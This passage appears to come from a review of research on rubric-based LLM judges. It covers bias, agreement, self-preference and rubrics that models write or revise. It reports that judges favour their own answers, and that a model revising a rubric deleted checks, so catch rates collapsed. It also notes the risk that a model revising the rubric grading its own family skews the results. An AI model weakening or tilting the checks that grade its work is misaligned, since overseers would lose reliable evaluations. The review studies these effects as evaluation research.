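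Agreement was also weak on some of the most important attributes. Among judges that chose different winners, agreement was 91.5% for harmfulness but 64.2% for factual accuracy. The data therefore support only the claim that when two judges both see a clear difference in an attribute, they usually agree on which answer has more of it, which is narrower than the claim that judges share the same perception.

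There is better evidence that judges weight attributes differently. Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute influenced each judge's overall verdicts. A judge's weights were nearly the same when they repeated the estimate on different data, but the weights varied considerably between judges. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

For four judges, a rubric listing six important attributes raised agreement with reference labels by 1.2 to 3.0 percentage points. Getting a separate verdict on each attribute and combining the verdicts with weights fitted to labelled examples raised it more, by 2.5 to 4.8 points. This method needs 12 judge calls per pair, because the judge compares the pair on each attribute in both orders.

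### Whether rubrics reduce bias

Evidence on whether rubrics reduce position bias is mixed. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that having judges write their own rubric led to 16.1% fewer inconsistent verdicts when the answers were swapped (a drop from 25% to 21%, for example) and 11.0% fewer contradictions within rankings. The paper attributes this to judges applying a different standard to each pair when they have no fixed one. In the Guardian study, however, forced choices on separate criteria usually made order matter more. The difference may be that a rubric for a single verdict makes the judge more consistent, while forcing a choice on every criterion creates more close calls in which order can affect the choice.

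Rubrics can also add order effects. Xu and colleagues found that scores shifted with the order of the score levels and, when a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, with the order of the criteria. Simplifying the scale didn't remove the bias towards a position in the list of levels. For five of their six judges, it was weakest with three or five levels and strongest with two or nine.

No controlled study has compared the influence of style on judges with and without a rubric. The judges that Tripathi and colleagues tested rarely called a tie when two answers differed only in style, even when they had exact formatting rules to apply. Precise criteria therefore don't stop style from deciding a comparison, but they may still weaken its influence.

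Pombal and colleagues gave judges the criteria in every format, so their study also can't show whether having criteria changes self-preference. On HealthBench, judges favoured their own answers more on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy, and more on negative criteria, where an answer loses points for a fault such as being too wordy. On IFEval, self-preference fell when the criteria that caused the most disagreement between judges were removed, but this also removes whatever those criteria measured.

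### More agreement without better verdicts

A clearer rubric can bring judges closer to one another without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model rewrite the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most, without using human labels. On SummEval, agreement between the judges rose by 0.069 (Krippendorff's alpha). Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, which suggests that the gain came from targeting the disputed ones. But the judges' rank correlation with the experts changed by only −0.007 (95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

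Judges can also agree almost perfectly on a bad standard. In the security test, three Claude models using the hand-written checks passed 96% to 100% of correct reports. When they used twelve checks written by a model, they passed 0% to 4%. A developer who looked only at agreement between judges would have rated the two rubrics about equally good.

Sharing criteria with LLM judges doesn't guarantee that they will interpret them as people do. Rao and Callison-Burch gave four judges the same descriptions for the learner essays. The judges' scores agreed with one another at a weighted kappa of 0.38, but with the human labels at only 0.18. Noise in the labels and the judges' shared severity could each explain part of that gap.

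### Length, halo and ignored weights

Criteria such as completeness, detail and depth tend to favour longer answers, so a rubric that scores them separately can reward length three times. A checklist of required points has the same weakness, because an answer that covers more material has more chances to pass. Whether length deserves credit depends on the task. In the JudgeProfile data, preferred answers tended to be wordier in one collection and less wordy in another.

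Halo can make a three-criterion rubric repeat the same verdict three times, although separate calls for each criterion reduced it on the Brazilian essays.

A judge that scores each criterion may still give an overall verdict that doesn't follow from those scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) measures this by finding the formula that best predicts the overall verdict from the criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) reports that, by this measure, the scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o mini's verdicts but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. DeepSeek's verdicts therefore can't closely follow any fixed set of weights. The 2026 paper calls the unexplained part implicit bias, but random error would also leave variation unexplained. Developers can avoid the problem by having a program calculate the overall score as a weighted total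 of the criterion scores.

### Rubrics that a model writes or revises

A model that writes a rubric may add requirements that aren't in the task. In the security test, nearly all the model-written checks that failed correct reports required extra content, such as advice on how to fix a weakness. The share of correct reports that passed stayed at 5.6% after the model revised the wording of its checks three times, but rose to 69.4% when each report was allowed one failed check.

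A good rubric can become much worse when a model revises it. When Claude Opus 5.5 revised the hand-written checks, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Another rubric, improved with human labels, included a check for whether a report had left out any real weakness. The model deleted this check as vague, and the share of unexpected omissions that were caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%.

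To trace the damage, Asgari and colleagues divided the credit or blame for each failed report equally among the checks it failed. Of the 186 checks the model deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had helped to fail a correct report.

They warn that if a model revises the rubric used to grade its own family's answers, the rubric could come to reflect that family's standards. They didn't test whether such a rubric raises the family's scores. Judges were more consistent when they used rubrics they had written themselves, but that doesn't answer the question, because a judge can apply its own preferences consistently.

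A small set of labelled answers offers some protection against revisions that make a rubric worse. Asgari and colleagues accepted a revision only if it passed tests on labelled examples, and they blocked changes to checks derived from human labels. On new security reports, this kept nine of ten deteriorating rubrics within 5 percentage points of their original quality.
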